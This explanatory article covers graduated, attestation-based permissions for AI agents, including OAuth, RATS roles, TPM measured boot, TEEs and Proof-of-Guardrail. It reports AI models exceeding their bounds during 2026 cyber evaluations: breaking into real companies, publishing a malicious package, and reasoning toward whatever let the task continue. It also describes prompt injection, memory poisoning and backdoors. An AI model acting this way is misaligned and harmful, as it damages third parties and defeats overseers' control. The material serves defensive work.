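# Graduated permissions for AI agents based on verified runtime state

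## What are state-based permissions, and why use them?

State-based permissions are a form of access control for AI agents. An agent here is a language model together with the software around it. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run functions outside the model, such as reading a file or sending a payment. Under state-based permissions, the tool calls open to an agent depend on what another party has verified about its runtime state, meaning its configuration, host, surroundings and session history at a given moment. An agent gets a wide set of tools and data if its state passes verification, and a narrower set or nothing at all if its state is unknown or has changed. The technique borrows from older work on securing servers and employees' laptops.

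### How agents get their authority today

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that organizations already use agents to process documents, answer customer queries and write production code. For example, an online retailer's customer-support agent might be allowed to read customer records, draft replies and issue refunds of up to $500. To do any of this, it must present a credential to the service that holds the records or moves the money. The credential is usually a token issued under OAuth, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes as the foundational standard for securing agents' access to APIs (the interfaces programs use to call one another's services).

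OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of someone who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to an authorization server and approves the request, and the server issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a specific scope (which data and operations) and lifetime. Hardt's sample token lasts 3,600 seconds. Before releasing the photos, the site has to confirm that the token is valid and unexpired and that its scope covers them. This check does not cover the software presenting the token. Hardt's definition of the client, the program that requests access, deliberately leaves open how the program is built and where it runs.

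Suppose the retailer's authorization server issues the support agent a one-hour token at 9:00. At 9:20 someone edits the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any customer's message, and tells it to issue refunds before asking questions. At 9:30 the hosting team swaps the model for a cheaper one. The token is still valid and still has a refund scope, so the payment service keeps paying the refunds the agent requests. At 10:00 the agent can exchange a refresh token, a longer-lived credential, for another access token with the same scope, and the server doesn't check the prompt or the model then either.

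Many companies use weaker controls than this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures in which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings, and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an endpoint accepting such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. The credentials also often grant more access than needed. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) mentions calendar integrations with administrator rights over a whole workspace and database readers that can also write.

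Proof-of-possession tokens protect against theft more than against changes to the agent. Each token works only for a holder of a particular cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token alone cannot replay it. But a support agent whose prompt has been edited still has the key, so it can still use the token.

### Identity, track record and verified state

A company can decide what to let an agent do based on who the agent is, how it has behaved, or what is running and where.

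OAuth covers identity, which is more complicated for an agent than for a person because an agent's name can refer to different things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its system prompt and tools), the workload (one running process or container) and the delegated identity that ties the agent to a person or company. Workload identity comes closest to checking what is running, because the issuing authority verifies some properties of the process before it issues a short-lived certificate. But it authenticates the container and not the content, so a container that loads its system prompt from a database can keep its certificate however many times that prompt is edited.

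A track-record system grants an agent authority based on its past conduct. *AgentCap* (2026) keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each agent, which rises slowly with normal outcomes and falls by 30% with each anomalous one, and it removes capabilities when the score drops below set thresholds. However, the record may no longer apply if the agent has changed. A thousand refunds handled correctly under an old prompt show how the agent behaved under that prompt, and it may behave differently under a new one. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the model plus everything around it (instructions, memory, tools, planning loop) as the party that holds the authority, so a change to any of these can leave the authority with a party that nobody evaluated. Zhang and Zhang also object that the agent's own session often produces the test results and execution histories that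 would justify giving it more authority, which gives the agent partial control over its own privileges.

The remaining ground is verified state. Someone approves a configuration and records a reference value for each part, typically a cryptographic hash, which is a short string that changes if the measured text or file changes at all. Before the agent acts, another component measures the parts again and compares the results with the reference values. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which separates identity, trust and attestation in its design, has a simple version of this. Just before the agent's model runs, a monitor checks that the model is the approved one, that each tool still points to the approved code, and that the hash of the system prompt matches. If any check fails, the monitor refuses the run. The support agent's changes at 9:20 and 9:30 would each have caused a refusal.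 However, the prototype makes its comparisons inside a single process. It doesn't measure the host or the container, and it signs nothing, so an outside party such as a payment provider gets no evidence to examine.

State-based permissions rely on verified state, but they also need delegated authority and a record of the agent's conduct. A matching set of hashes shows the payment service that an approved configuration is requesting a refund, but not on whose behalf. The OAuth token provides that information. Matching hashes also can't guarantee how the agent will behave, because, as Otsuka and colleagues stress, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. An agent whose hashes all match may still obey an instruction hidden in a customer's email (prompt injection), and a record of its conduct may catch this when the hashes do not.

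### One refund, step by step

The standard vocabulary for this kind of checking comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. Attestation is signed evidence about a system's state that another party can check. A single refund involves all the roles in attestation.

A customer writes that a $180 coffee grinder arrived broken. The agent drafts an apology and makes a tool call to refund $180. The call goes first to the enforcement point, code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. Here the enforcement point is a gateway in front of the payment service, and it holds the call until it has a decision.

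The attester is the system being examined, here the support agent and its host. A component beneath the model measures the prompt, the model, the tools and the host software, and signs the result as evidence. The language model does not produce this evidence itself, because an attacker who controlled its instructions could also control its answer. For the same reason, Birkholz and colleagues have each layer of a system measure the layer above it.

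The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values that the retailer recorded when it approved the agent. It finds that the prompt, model, tools and host all match, and records this in a signed appraisal result that is valid for a limited time.

The relying party, here the retailer's refund system, uses that conclusion to decide what the agent may do. Its own rule is that refunds of up to $500 require an approved prompt, an approved model and a verified host. The $180 refund satisfies the rule, so the gateway releases the call, and the payment service checks the OAuth token as before. If the prompt hash had been wrong, the relying party could have restricted the agent to drafting replies, and the gateway would have refused the refund or sent it to a member of staff. Errico gives the enforcement point five possible responses: allow the action, deny it, modify it, defer it until more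 is known, or ask for further authorization.

The verifier appraises the agent's state, and the relying party uses the result to decide what the agent may do, such as issue refunds, without having to interpret a raw hash. Birkholz and colleagues justify separating these roles by distinguishing trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice someone makes about that system. A payment provider and a newsletter service could receive the same appraisal result and reasonably make different choices.

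Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for these messages. In the passport model, the agent's host sends its evidence to the verifier, gets the result back and presents it wherever it needs access. In the background-check model, the host gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model lets the host use one result for many requests, but the host may still be using that result after the state it describes has changed.

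### Where the idea comes from

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have no more authority than its job requires. OAuth applies it when access is granted, and Hardt advises clients to request the smallest scope that will do. The principle gives less guidance on what should happen to the grant afterwards. According to Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, a right in classic access control exists whether or not anyone is using it, and it permits repeated access until someone revokes it. The support agent's token works the same way during the hour it is valid.

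In 2004, Park and Sandhu proposed that access decisions continue while access is in use. Their model combines authorizations, which test attributes of the user and the object; obligations, which are actions the user must take; and conditions, which are facts about the environment, such as whether the system is on normal status, on high alert or under attack. Each can be checked before access begins, or continuously or periodically during it, and a failure during access can end it immediately. They noted that ongoing authorization was rarely implemented. They also left implementers to ensure that the attributes are current and come from a trusted source. Attestation can be that source for the attributes of running software.

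The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied similar thinking to office networks. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* holds that no device should be trusted merely because it is on the company's own network, and calls for each device's security to be evaluated before access and throughout the session. A policy engine makes the access decision using a "trust algorithm". The algorithm draws on a database of subjects and their attributes, sometimes including past behavior, and a database of devices, whose recorded status it compares with what it can observe, such as software versions, integrity and patch level. The decision could therefore already combine identity, track record and verified state, although NIST mainly had in mind employees with laptops.

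NIST's algorithm has two main designs. One grants access only if the request meets every criterion set for the resource. The other combines weighted inputs into a score and, if the score is below a threshold, denies the request or reduces the privileges, for example to read-only access to a file. NIST's later draft guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), describes assessing risk continuously and in real time to establish and maintain access, with the health of the requesting device among the criteria. Security engineers call this risk-adaptive access control, in which permissions tighten or loosen as the estimated risk changes. An unapproved prompt counts against the support agent in the same way that a missing security patch counts against the laptop.

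### Why graduate the access?

Attestation can control a single switch that gives the agent all its tools if every measurement matches and none if any measurement fails. This is right for some services, such as Birkholz and colleagues' example of a bank's system that refuses to transact with any system not known to be in a good state. They also allow for reduced access. This is useful because a mismatch is often harmless. For example, a retailer may edit its support prompt for every sale and every change in returns policy. With a single switch, each edit that reaches production before anyone updates the reference value takes the support desk offline, and after a few such outages the staff have good reason to loosen the check. With permission levels (an ordered series of sets of tools, data and actions), the agent can keep drafting replies for people to send while refunds are on hold. It can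 also do this when the verifier is unreachable, since lacking a current result is different from having a bad one.

Zhang and Zhang reach a similar conclusion from the user's perspective. If a user grants broad authority, work can continue, but later versions of the agent silently inherit excess authority. A narrow, fixed grant eventually blocks useful work or brings back repeated confirmation requests, which cause consent fatigue. Their solution lets active authority shrink freely but grow only on specified evidence, up to a ceiling fixed when the user made the grant. For the support agent, $500 would be such a ceiling, and no verification result could raise it.

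The drawback of graduated permissions is the amount of policy someone has to write. If the retailer checks six facts and each either matches or does not, there are 64 combinations; if each can also be unknown, there are 729. An on/off switch needs one rule to cover them all, but graduated permissions must assign every combination to a level. Scores shorten the list but can hide mistakes. With five facts worth 20 points each and a threshold of 75, an agent with an unapproved prompt and everything else in order scores 80 and can still issue refunds. Park and Sandhu conceded that theirs was "a fairly complex model" but thought the complexity appropriate to the systems of the day. NIST says that setting criteria or weights for each resource takes planning and testing, and that administrators should expect a tuning phase in which misconfigured rules deny requests that should succeed. Those denials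 produce complaints, but a rule that is too loose draws none until someone exploits it.

Reduced access can also be unsafe, depending on which permissions remain. If the support agent's prompt contains a clerical error, it is sensible to stop the agent from issuing refunds while still letting it read records and draft replies. But if an attacker edited the prompt, the agent can still read every customer's address and order history, and may be able to put them into a reply. An agent in an unknown state therefore has to be limited to permissions that the retailer would accept an attacker having. For this agent, that probably means drafting replies from the customer's own message, without access to records, and having a person send them.

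## Which facts about an agent should its permissions depend on?

A retailer could check hundreds of facts about its support agent before letting it issue a refund. A fact is worth checking if a change in it could let the agent do harm, and if something other than the language model can observe the change. These facts fall into four groups: the agent's configuration, its host, its surroundings and its session history. Checks should cover more than one group, because even a perfect check of the system prompt would miss a tampered operating system. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides an agent into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

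A hash can verify some of these facts, such as whether the prompt file still contains the approved text. Others need a live test of what is possible at that moment. A program tries something, such as opening a connection from the agent's machine to an outside website, and records what happens.

### Configuration

The configuration includes the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the guardrails (filters that block certain inputs, outputs or actions) and any memory from earlier conversations. It also includes what Reid and colleagues call the harness, the program that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The harness can contain approval checkpoints, so a changed harness might skip the step where a staff member confirms a large refund.

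A tool definition has a description, which the model reads, and a pointer to the code that runs. Chu describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions in the description, so that an agent leaks data while it appears to use an ordinary tool. The retailer's host can hash the description, but if another company runs the tool, the host can't hash the code, which that company can change at any time.

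Prompts change more often than tools, perhaps every week in a shop with regular sales. The retailer can't ignore even a short edit, since Reid and colleagues report that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. A plain hash of the prompt stops working if the harness inserts today's date or the customer's name, because the hash then differs in every conversation. The retailer can instead hash the fixed template and have the harness check that each inserted value has the expected form.

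The model is harder to check because most retailers won't run one themselves. They send text to a provider's API and get text back, so the agent's host can record which model it asked for but can't measure the model or the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. A customer's host had nothing it could hash to detect them. Providers can also change a service on purpose. The blogger epheria writes in *Nerfed Claude* that Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 having lowered the model's reasoning effort without announcing it. The retailer can send a fixed set of test questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones, but ordinary variation between answers will hide small changes, so any stronger evidence has to come from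 the provider.

Memory poses a different problem because nobody approved its contents. If the support agent saves a note after each conversation, its memory legitimately changes hundreds of times a day. The memory store can hash the notes after each write, which would expose edits made without the agent's involvement but not a harmful note that the agent wrote itself. Chu describes a document, retrieved during a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. Chu also cites MINJA, an attack that plants false memories using only ordinary queries and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. The retailer could avoid the problem by letting the agent issue refunds only in sessions that start with an empty memory.

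### Host

The host is the machine and system software that the agent runs on. Its boot chain is the sequence of programs that start the machine, its kernel is the core of the operating system, and the container image is the package of files that the agent's process starts from. Anyone who controls the kernel can read the agent's credentials or replace the prompt after another program has measured it.

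Hashes work best here because the files are fixed, their publishers release them in numbered versions, and legitimate changes come with security patches and new releases, which the retailer usually knows about in advance. A security chip (TPM) or a hardware-isolated area (TEE) can take or protect the measurements, so the retailer doesn't have to trust the operating system it is checking.

But verifying an agent's host reveals little about the agent's authority. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) propose a Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a framework for managing the identities that software uses to act. It includes a requirement they call capability attestation. They argue that verifying the agent's hardware is not enough, and that a relying party must also be able to verify which tools the agent may invoke, which classes of data it may access and what constraints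 apply to its behavior. They draw on a proposal to put these facts into signed statements attached to the agent's identity. The support agent's statement might list order lookup, draft replies and refunds of up to $500.

This kind of attestation covers what the agent is *authorized* to do, which can differ from what it is *able* to do. If a developer left a command-line tool in the support agent's container, the signed list would still be accurate, but the agent could run commands that nobody had authorized. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools when the session starts and including it in the hardware measurement, so that the evidence also shows that no other tools are available. They label this partial remedy speculative and acknowledge that tools can still combine in ways nobody approved. An agent that can read customer records and send email could leak the records, even if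 both tools passed review. Whether it can send them to a stranger depends on its network access, which neither the host's hashes nor the tool list shows.

### Surroundings

The surroundings are whatever the agent can reach and affect: the network routes out of its machine, the sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it), the credentials attached to it, and whether the systems at the other end are live or test copies. If the retailer's developers test a new prompt in a copy of the support agent that still holds the live payment credential, any payments it makes to their invented customers will use real money, even if the prompt, model and container all match their reference values.

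Several AI developers had this kind of failure in 2026 while testing their models' hacking skills. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models before release, built the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left the machines connected to the internet.

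In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

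Trying to reach a public address from the test machine before each run would have revealed the open network route, because the attempt should have failed but would have succeeded. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths before the evaluations among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In a longer assessment published in September, it said it believed that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A hash of the prompt would not have helped, because the false claim about the internet was part of the prompt that Anthropic meant to use.

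The September assessment also shows how little anyone had recorded about the environments Claude ran in. Anthropic's first review covered the runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but missed others that also had it. Among those, the company found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further cases as serious. If a program had tested for internet access at the start of each run and logged the result, Anthropic could have looked up which runs had it.

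The models' statements about their surroundings were unreliable. Early in its written reasoning, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. In July Anthropic accepted such statements as evidence of what the models believed. In September it withdrew that interpretation and described the reasoning as biased toward whatever conclusion let the task continue. An enforcement point therefore shouldn't accept an agent's own account of whether it is connected to live systems.

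Other developers' models also reached real systems through the same open route. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) named Meta as another affected developer. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The four developers' failures were not independent, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, although Anthropic describes three different scenarios. Irregular also says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That makes them hard to find by reading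 logs, especially logs full of attacks that the models were supposed to carry out, whereas the open route could have been found before the first turn.

A check on the route would have helped the UK government's AI Security Institute less, because it deliberately gave its test agents internet access in July so that they could download tools. A live test would have found the route open, as expected. According to OpenAI, the institute's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but the institute didn't explain in it how they could use the internet. The institute identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the test's boundary. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. To be useful, the reference value would have had to list the addresses the agents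 could reach, and even an approved address can offer services that nobody meant them to use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks its testing partners to block all outside connections by default except those to the model's API, to keep the API keys outside the sandbox, and to verify this configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin. Hashing the firewall's settings would take less work than this escape test, but the settings show only what someone intended to block.

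### Session history

The session history is the record of what the agent has read and done since the session began. It is the only one of the four groups that necessarily changes when the agent reads an email containing hidden instructions. The enforcement point can easily keep this record because every tool call passes through it. Because the history grows with each call, the retailer has no reference value to compare it with and has to write rules about it instead. For example, a rule might hold any refund the agent requests after opening an attachment.

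History also matters because an approved model doesn't always behave the same way. In Anthropic's July account, the research model stopped its attack once it had reasoned that the target was real, which looked like good judgment. For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript. It continued the attack in most of these attempts, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been luck. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply to real systems.

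Kurtz and Krawiecka distinguish attesting the substrate (the code and hardware) from attesting behavior. If a program always follows the same path, verifying its code effectively verifies what it will do. But an agent's path depends on reasoning that nobody can specify in advance. The retailer therefore has to base the refund limit on what the worst plausible run could do with the same tools, credentials and network routes, rather than on a typical run.

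### Keeping the reference values current

Someone has to keep the approved values up to date. If the hash of a new prompt is missing, refunds will be refused and the mistake will soon be noticed. It is easier to miss an old hash that should have been removed. If the retailer withdraws a prompt because customers have learned to exploit it, but leaves its hash on the approved list, an attacker can restore that prompt and still pass the check.

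Kurtz and Krawiecka call for a registry that records each agent's owner, purpose, access and next review date, and is updated whenever the agent moves, changes owners or gains access. They don't discuss reference values there, but the same registry could hold them. For the support agent, the release process could record the hash of each new prompt after someone other than its author approves it. The process would accept both the old and new hashes while the change rolls out, then delete the old one.

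The volume of changes can overwhelm reviewers. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments for its models faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for roughly a month, flagged over 10% of the environments in use and required each repaired one to pass a new certification. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed the automated warnings as false positives. A retailer whose staff approve prompt changes all day may similarly end up with a list of hashes for text that nobody has read closely.

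Expected results of live tests need less frequent updates, since one such as "no connection to any public address" can stay valid for years. Outside changes can still make them obsolete. Irregular checked its fictional company name but missed a little-known domain that matched it. It now says testers should repeat the check before each run, because people constantly register new domains.

For the support agent, the facts might look like this. The rates of change are assumptions about a mid-sized retailer.

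| Fact | What a change could allow | Who can observe it | Legitimate changes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Different decisions about refunds | The provider; the host sees only the name | Every few months, plus unannounced changes | Provider's evidence, or test questions |
| System prompt | Refunds without questions | The host | Weekly | Hash of the template |
| Tool definitions | Refund calls that run other code | The host; for outside tools, their operator | Monthly | Hash |
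| Guardrails | Blocked actions going through | The host, or the provider if it runs the filters | Monthly | Hash, plus an input that the filter should block |
| Memory | One customer's text steering another's refund | The memory store | Every conversation | Hash for outside edits only |
| Boot chain and kernel | Theft of credentials, false measurements | TPM or TEE | Monthly patches | Hash |
| Container image | Extra tools or altered harness code | The host | Every release | Hash |
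| Network routes out | Customer data sent to strangers | A test program on the agent's machine | A few times a year | Live test |
| Payment credential | Real refunds from a test copy | The payment provider | Every few months | Live query to the provider |
| Session history | Refunds that follow a hidden instruction | The enforcement point | Every tool call | Running record and rules |

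## How can another party verify an agent's configuration and environment?

A payment provider that receives a refund request from the retailer's agent can't inspect the retailer's machine. If software on that machine reports that the prompt, container and kernel are the approved ones, the provider can't check the report, and an intruder who controls the machine can send the same one. Attestation addresses this by signing the report with a key that the software under examination can't reach, because it is stored in a security chip (TPM) or protected by a hardware-isolated area (TEE). The provider still has to trust the company that made the chip or runs the cloud.

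### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash to the TPM. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on other components to supply its measurements. Nothing measures the first component to run, so it has to be trustworthy from the start. Manufacturers vouch for it and make it hard to modify, for example by storing it in read-only memory.

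The TPM keeps the measurements in registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register used for boot. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM computes

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero, and only a restart sets it back. If B, K and A are the hashes of the bootloader, the kernel and the program that launches the agent, the register goes through three values:

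R1 = H(0 || B), R2 = H(R1 || K), R3 = H(R2 || A)

For example, suppose that B is 412, K is 275 and A is 638, and that H is a simplified rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits.

| What the machine loads | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sequence: 412, 275, 638 | 412 | 159 | 751 |
| Last two swapped: 412, 638, 275 | 412 | 522 | 929 |
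| Kernel measurement left out: 412, 638 | 412 | 522 | – |
| Altered kernel: 412, 276, 638 | 412 | 160 | 758 |

Only the approved sequence ends at 751. Order matters because each value depends on everything before it, whereas a plain sum would be 1,325 for both the approved and the swapped order. The toy rule is easy to cheat, though. An attacker who leaves out the kernel's measurement and reaches 522 can extend the register with 97 to get 751. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number if the register uses SHA-256.

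Each stage measures the next one before running it, so a tampered kernel's hash is already in the register by the time the kernel gets control. The kernel can falsify later measurements, but it can't remove the record of itself.

A single final value is awkward to check because accepting five versions of each of the retailer's three components gives 125 acceptable values. The host therefore also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the register's value, the log is complete and in order, and the verifier can compare each entry with a list of 15 reference values. The log needs no separate protection, since any edit would change the calculated result.

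The verifier requests the register's value by sending the host a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values together to produce a quote. The private key stays inside the TPM, which won't sign a message with it if software has composed that message to look like a quote. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the log matches the registers. Without the nonce, the host could save a good quote, install a different kernel, and then send the saved quote. The nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier's request, but not how long the verifier can rely on it.

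Cloud machines usually have a virtual TPM, which is software that the cloud provider runs. Its quotes are only as reliable as the provider's protection of that software.

### Files that change after boot

Measured boot ends before the agent starts work, but the host may then run for months while staff install new containers and edit prompts. Linux can continue the chain of measurements with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program runs or opens a file that the measurement policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register before the program gets the contents. If someone edits the file and a program opens it again, the kernel adds the new hash to the log. A quote taken after that can therefore reveal that the file changed.

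A common built-in measurement policy covers executables, shared libraries and files that the administrator account reads. But developers often write an agent's harness in Python or JavaScript, where the executable is a general-purpose interpreter and the harness is a text file it reads. If the interpreter runs under an ordinary account, the policy measures the interpreter but not the harness. The retailer would have to add rules for the harness and the prompt file.

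Even with the right rules, IMA can't measure a prompt that the harness fetches from a database on another machine, because the host never opens the prompt as a file. IMA also misses changes to a running program's memory. Programs open files in a different order each day, so the register has no single correct final value, and the verifier has to work through a log that can contain thousands of entries.

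Engineers have not yet agreed on how to extend attestation beyond launch. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review from a US nonprofit research organization, divides evidence into three layers: the platform and its firmware, the application image, and the runtime state, which includes the kernel and the memory of running programs. MITRE's announcement of the draft, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, calls attestation at launch foundational to confidential computing (the use of TEEs to protect data while software processes it) but says that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined."

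### Trusted execution environments

A TPM quote for the support agent's machine covers a lot of software unrelated to refunds, and it does not stop an administrator from reading the agent's memory. A TEE addresses both problems. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that a TEE runs code in an isolated region that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) can read or modify. This region is often called an enclave, and its evidence can cover just one program and the files packaged with it.

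*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attestation procedure for a program f whose source code is public. The platform loads f and records its hash as the measurement m. The program takes an input x, and possibly a secret s, and produces an output r. It then computes d = Hash(x, r) and requests an attestation document from the platform. The platform puts m and d into the document and signs it with a key that the machine's operator can't use directly. A chain of certificates connects that key to the platform's owner, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Intel.

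Anyone who has x, r and the document can now check that the signature traces back to AWS or Intel, that m matches the value they get by building f from its source code, and that hashing x and r gives d. All three checks are necessary. The platform would sign any bytes the program supplied as d, so d is evidence about the output only because m identifies a program that always hashes the real input and output. Someone who checked d but not m could accept a document from a program that writes whatever its operator likes.

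The same field can tie the evidence to a network connection. A dishonest operator could run the approved program in an enclave, obtain a genuine document from it, and use a different program to handle the customers' traffic. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues have the enclave put a hash of its connection certificate into the document along with the client's nonce. The client compares that hash with the certificate on the connection it opened. If they match, the connection ends inside the attested program.

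The measurement m describes what the platform loaded, so it doesn't change if the program later reads a new prompt from a database, or if an attacker exploits a bug and takes the program over. The retailer can cover the prompt in two ways. It can build the prompt into the image, so that m includes it, but then every weekly edit requires a new image and a new reference value. Alternatively, the measured program can hash whatever prompt it loads and put that hash into the signed data. The image then stays the same for months, and the retailer updates only the prompt's reference value. Anyone relying on this has to confirm from the source code that the program hashes the prompt it uses. Some platforms also provide a place for later measurements. For example, Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, has registers that software can extend after launch by the same rule as a TPM's.

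The signed data can also include the result of a live test, such as an attempt to reach a public website. Birkholz and colleagues define evidence broadly enough to include telemetry and inferences. However, an enclave often depends on its host for networking. On the AWS platform that Xie and colleagues used, the host makes the enclave's outgoing connections, so a dishonest host could block the test and allow the connection afterwards. Evidence from the firewall would be better if someone other than the host's operator controls the firewall. Birkholz and colleagues describe a way to include such evidence, a "composite device" in which one lead attester gathers signed evidence from several others. Their example is a large router made of separate units, but the parts could also be the agent's host, its graphics processor and the firewall.

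### From evidence to an appraisal result

The verifier needs other inputs besides the signed evidence. One is an endorsement, a signed statement, usually from the hardware's manufacturer, that the device can measure and sign properly. The verifier stores the manufacturer's public key and accepts devices that the manufacturer has endorsed. A stricter option is to store the keys of individual machines. Birkholz and colleagues recommend considering this because someone who physically holds a device can attack it in ways that a remote intruder can't. A retailer with 20 servers in its own building might accept only those 20.

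Another input is the set of reference values. Measurements don't always have to match these exactly. For instance, a policy might accept any kernel version above a certain number. For software, Xie and colleagues want the values to come from source code that the client, or a coding agent working for the client, has read and rebuilt. Otherwise a matching measurement shows only that the operator is running the program it said it would run, and that program could be malicious. Deriving the values from source requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same image, byte for byte.

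Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, so a retailer that hosts its own model has to rely more on the publisher. Many publishers describe their models in a model card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that publishers sign claims about how they trained and packaged a model and attach them to a hash of the exact file. A gate would check the claims before the file enters a company's systems and then allow, quarantine or block it. The hash of an admitted file could also serve as the verifier's reference value. Their position paper has no experimental results, and Tan and colleagues concede that their checks can't fully detect a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

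The verifier's owner writes the rules for judging evidence, so the payment provider should care who runs the verifier. If the retailer runs it, the provider is still relying on the retailer's word. A provider that doubts an outside verifier can first request attestation of the verifier's own software.

In the background-check model, the payment provider receives the evidence to forward it, so it may learn which software versions the retailer runs. In the passport model, it sees only the result. The passport model needs a common format for results because many relying parties have to read them. In the background-check model, the relying party can forward evidence without understanding its format.

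*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a common format and a set of claims for attesting to the state and characteristics of a device or other system. A token can be encoded in a compact binary form or as a JSON Web Token, which many services already use for OAuth access tokens. A payment provider could therefore read attestation claims with much of its existing login software. The specification is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, while the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues is informational. Two companies using the format would still need a profile, a narrower agreement on which claims about an AI agent a token must contain.

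### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built and tested Proof-of-Guardrail, a TEE scheme that lets an agent's developer prove to users that a guardrail ran while keeping the rest of the agent private. For example, the developer of a bot that gives financial advice might say that a guardrail checks every answer. The developer doesn't want to publish the bot's prompt, but without proof, users can't tell whether the developer has skipped or weakened the guardrail.

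The prototype runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and post on messaging platforms, inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines. The enclave image contains a small Linux kernel, software libraries, the guardrail and a startup script. The script isolates the network and starts a local proxy, which is the only model server in OpenClaw's settings. The proxy intercepts every input, tool call and output and applies the guardrail. The measurement covers all of this but not the developer's private agent, which enters the enclave afterwards as the secret input.

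To test their prototype, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification caught the tampering in all 210. The trials confirm that the prototype performs its cryptographic checks correctly, but none involved an attack from inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues warn that an unmeasured agent able to run commands there might bypass the guardrail, and they suggest restricting what the developer loads to prompts and similar text that can't execute.

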